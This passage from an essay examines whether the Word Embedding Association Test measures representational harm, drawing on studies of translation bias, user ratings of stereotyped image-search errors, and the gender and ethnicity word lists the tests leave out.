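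The version published in *Science* changed the wording. In it, a bias is "stereotyped" if it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and actions that people or machines take because of that bias are "prejudiced". Under these later definitions, WEAT can detect a stereotyped bias if researchers already know from other evidence that such associations do harm. It can't detect prejudice, because prejudice is defined by actions and WEAT examines only vectors.

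One of the ten original tests shows how hard it is to tell whether an association is a harm. Words for mental illness were closer to words for temporary things, and words for physical illness were closer to words for permanent things (d = 1.38). This could reflect that many episodes of depression end, or the dismissive idea that a depressed person should just get over it. The draft mentions that people with mental illnesses face more stigma than people with physical ones, and raises the questions of whether the association is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it.

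Whether an association is a harm can also depend on the task. The draft contrasts a program that assesses job applicants, where gender stereotypes about occupations would be bad, with one that reads historical job adverts to estimate whether men or women did the work, where the stereotypes are the information it needs. Caliskan and colleagues were therefore sceptical of debiasing the vectors themselves, writing that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought." They preferred to control what a program does with the information. That advice is more useful to a company that builds the whole product than to one that publishes vectors for strangers to use.

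### Performance gaps and portrayals

The experiments that found little correlation between WEAT and application bias compared how many mistakes a system made about different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues class such performance gaps as allocative harms and list their reliance on these gaps as a limitation of their study. They suggest that systems that generate text would be better for studying representational harm.

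Blodgett and colleagues count differences in performance between groups as a representational harm, while Corvi and colleagues treat quality of service as a separate category. Under either classification, a gap in recall doesn't measure how a system portrays anyone. A hate speech detector outputs only a yes or a no, so it doesn't describe men or women, even if it makes more mistakes about one group. The lack of a correlation for hate speech is therefore good evidence against using WEAT to predict such a detector's errors, but hardly any evidence about whether WEAT tracks demeaning portrayals.

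There are some signs that it might. The 2016 draft describes a test of Google Translate on Turkish, which has no separate words for *he* and *she*. The program translated "O bir doktor" as "He is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". Across 50 occupations it chose *he* for most and *she* for about a quarter, and the gender association of each occupation's vector almost perfectly predicted the choice. The translations themselves portray doctors as men and nurses as women. But the test covers only one program from 2016 and compares occupations within it. Predicting which of two translation programs will stereotype more is much harder, especially as both may have learned from similar text.

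Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also cite a study by Jesse Vig and others in which a text generator's embedding layer affected gender bias more than its other layers did. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of contextual models, the gender score with matched word lists correlated strongly with the toxicity of generated text, but this was probably partly luck, and a program judged the toxicity. None of these studies asked the people portrayed for their views.

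To test directly whether WEAT tracks representational harm, researchers could try many embeddings in a system whose output people see, such as a search engine, and ask members of the groups concerned how harmful they find the results. They could then check whether embeddings with higher WEAT scores produced results that people found more harmful. None of the studies described here includes such a test, so the question remains open.

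### Asking people what harms them

Psychologists and computer scientists have started to measure the harm itself, though with images rather than word vectors. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied errors in photo searches, such as a search for "oven" that returns a picture of a woman and no oven.

They began by asking 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically associated with women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags for women and ties for men, counted as stereotypes for more than half of the people who judged them. Nobody chose keyboards, although earlier researchers had used the word "stereotype" for a program's tendency to see keyboards in photos of men. The earlier examples also included a link between forks and women, which only one person in 26 made. Researchers who choose test words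 by intuition can evidently measure associations that few people recognise.

People also disagreed about what made a stereotype harmful. The most common reasons were that it discourages people from doing something (40%) or tells them what they ought to do (26%). One participant thought that linking women with dining tables "puts women in a box". Cosine similarity can't separate a stereotype like this from the plain observation that women often carry handbags.

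Wang and colleagues next showed 600 people pages of search results with mistakes that reinforced a stereotype (ovens and women), went against it (ovens and men), or were neutral (bowls and women). The participants then answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes and labelled some photos. Seeing the stereotyped mistakes made no statistically significant difference. With about 200 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a few minutes with a search page can't reproduce years of exposure. Some earlier studies of image search found very small changes in people's beliefs about who does which job.

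The results differed when the researchers asked people how harmful the mistakes felt. The table shows how much more harmful people found mistakes that reinforced a stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 9. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Experiment | Compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, household objects and similar items | Neutral mistakes | 1.06* | 0.18 |
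| 100 people, household objects and similar items | Mistakes that go against a stereotype | 0.73* | −0.16 |
| 300 people, wider range of objects | Neutral mistakes | 0.67* | 0.33* |
| 300 people, wider range of objects | Mistakes that go against a stereotype | 0.25* | −0.34* |

This is evidence that stereotyped output can upset the people it portrays even when it doesn't measurably change anyone's beliefs. The differences are modest, and asking about harm may prompt people to report it. But prompting alone wouldn't explain why women and men answered differently.

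The last row is a problem for anyone who wants to define harm by asking people. Men found some mistakes more harmful when they went against the stereotype, mainly mistakes about things people wear, such as lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suspect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. They may well be right, but that is a value judgement that can't be derived from the ratings. The need for such judgements also makes it harder to follow Blodgett and colleagues' recommendation that research should centre on the experiences of affected communities, since somebody has to decide whose experiences count.

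### Who the lists leave out

WEAT's gender tests compare *he* with *she*, or names like John with names like Amy, so they leave out people who are neither men nor women. Van der Wal and colleagues report the view that binary measures of gender are potentially harmful in themselves, because they add to the lack of recognition of other genders. Adding a third word list wouldn't easily fix this. A static embedding has a single vector for *they*, which mostly reflects its use as a plural, and newer pronouns are rare enough for frequency to distort their scores. The experiments with people have the same gap, because the recruitment platform Wang and colleagues used let them select participants only as "male" or "female".

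The name lists are just as narrow. The three ethnicity tests among the original ten all compare European American with African American names, so they don't cover Hispanic, Asian or Indigenous Americans, or minorities in any other country. They also miss the many Black Americans whose first names aren't distinctive. The résumé test lists some of the career test's sixteen names, including Greg and Sarah, as European American, and none as African American. The career test's d of 1.81 may therefore reveal little about how the same text portrays Black women.

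WEAT can barely detect erasure, the representational harm of failing to recognise that a group exists, because a group that rarely appears in the training text will have few usable vectors. Testers usually drop the rare words, as Caliskan and colleagues did with some African American names. That makes sense statistically, but it removes the evidence that the text seldom mentions people with those names. A tester can keep that evidence by publishing the list of dropped words with the score.

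### Describing texts

A historian who studies how newspapers portrayed women doesn't need WEAT to predict a program's behaviour, and debiasing the vectors would destroy the evidence. James Zou, who worked on the study of a century of American text, told Stanford News that embeddings can serve as a "microscope" for historical changes in stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models but still recommend it for describing human texts. Blodgett and colleagues' criticisms also don't apply directly to this work, because their survey left out papers that measure bias in texts.

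Caliskan and colleagues went further and suggested that WEAT might reveal the implicit associations of people who can't take a test, such as historical populations. That claim requires more evidence. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that showing a score to be valid for a model doesn't make it valid for a society. For gender, comparisons with census figures and old surveys supply some of that evidence. For ethnicity there is less to compare with, and a change in how often a newspaper prints certain names can look like a change in attitude. Newspaper writers in 1910 were also a small part of the population, so even an accurate score describes their writing better than other people's attitudes.
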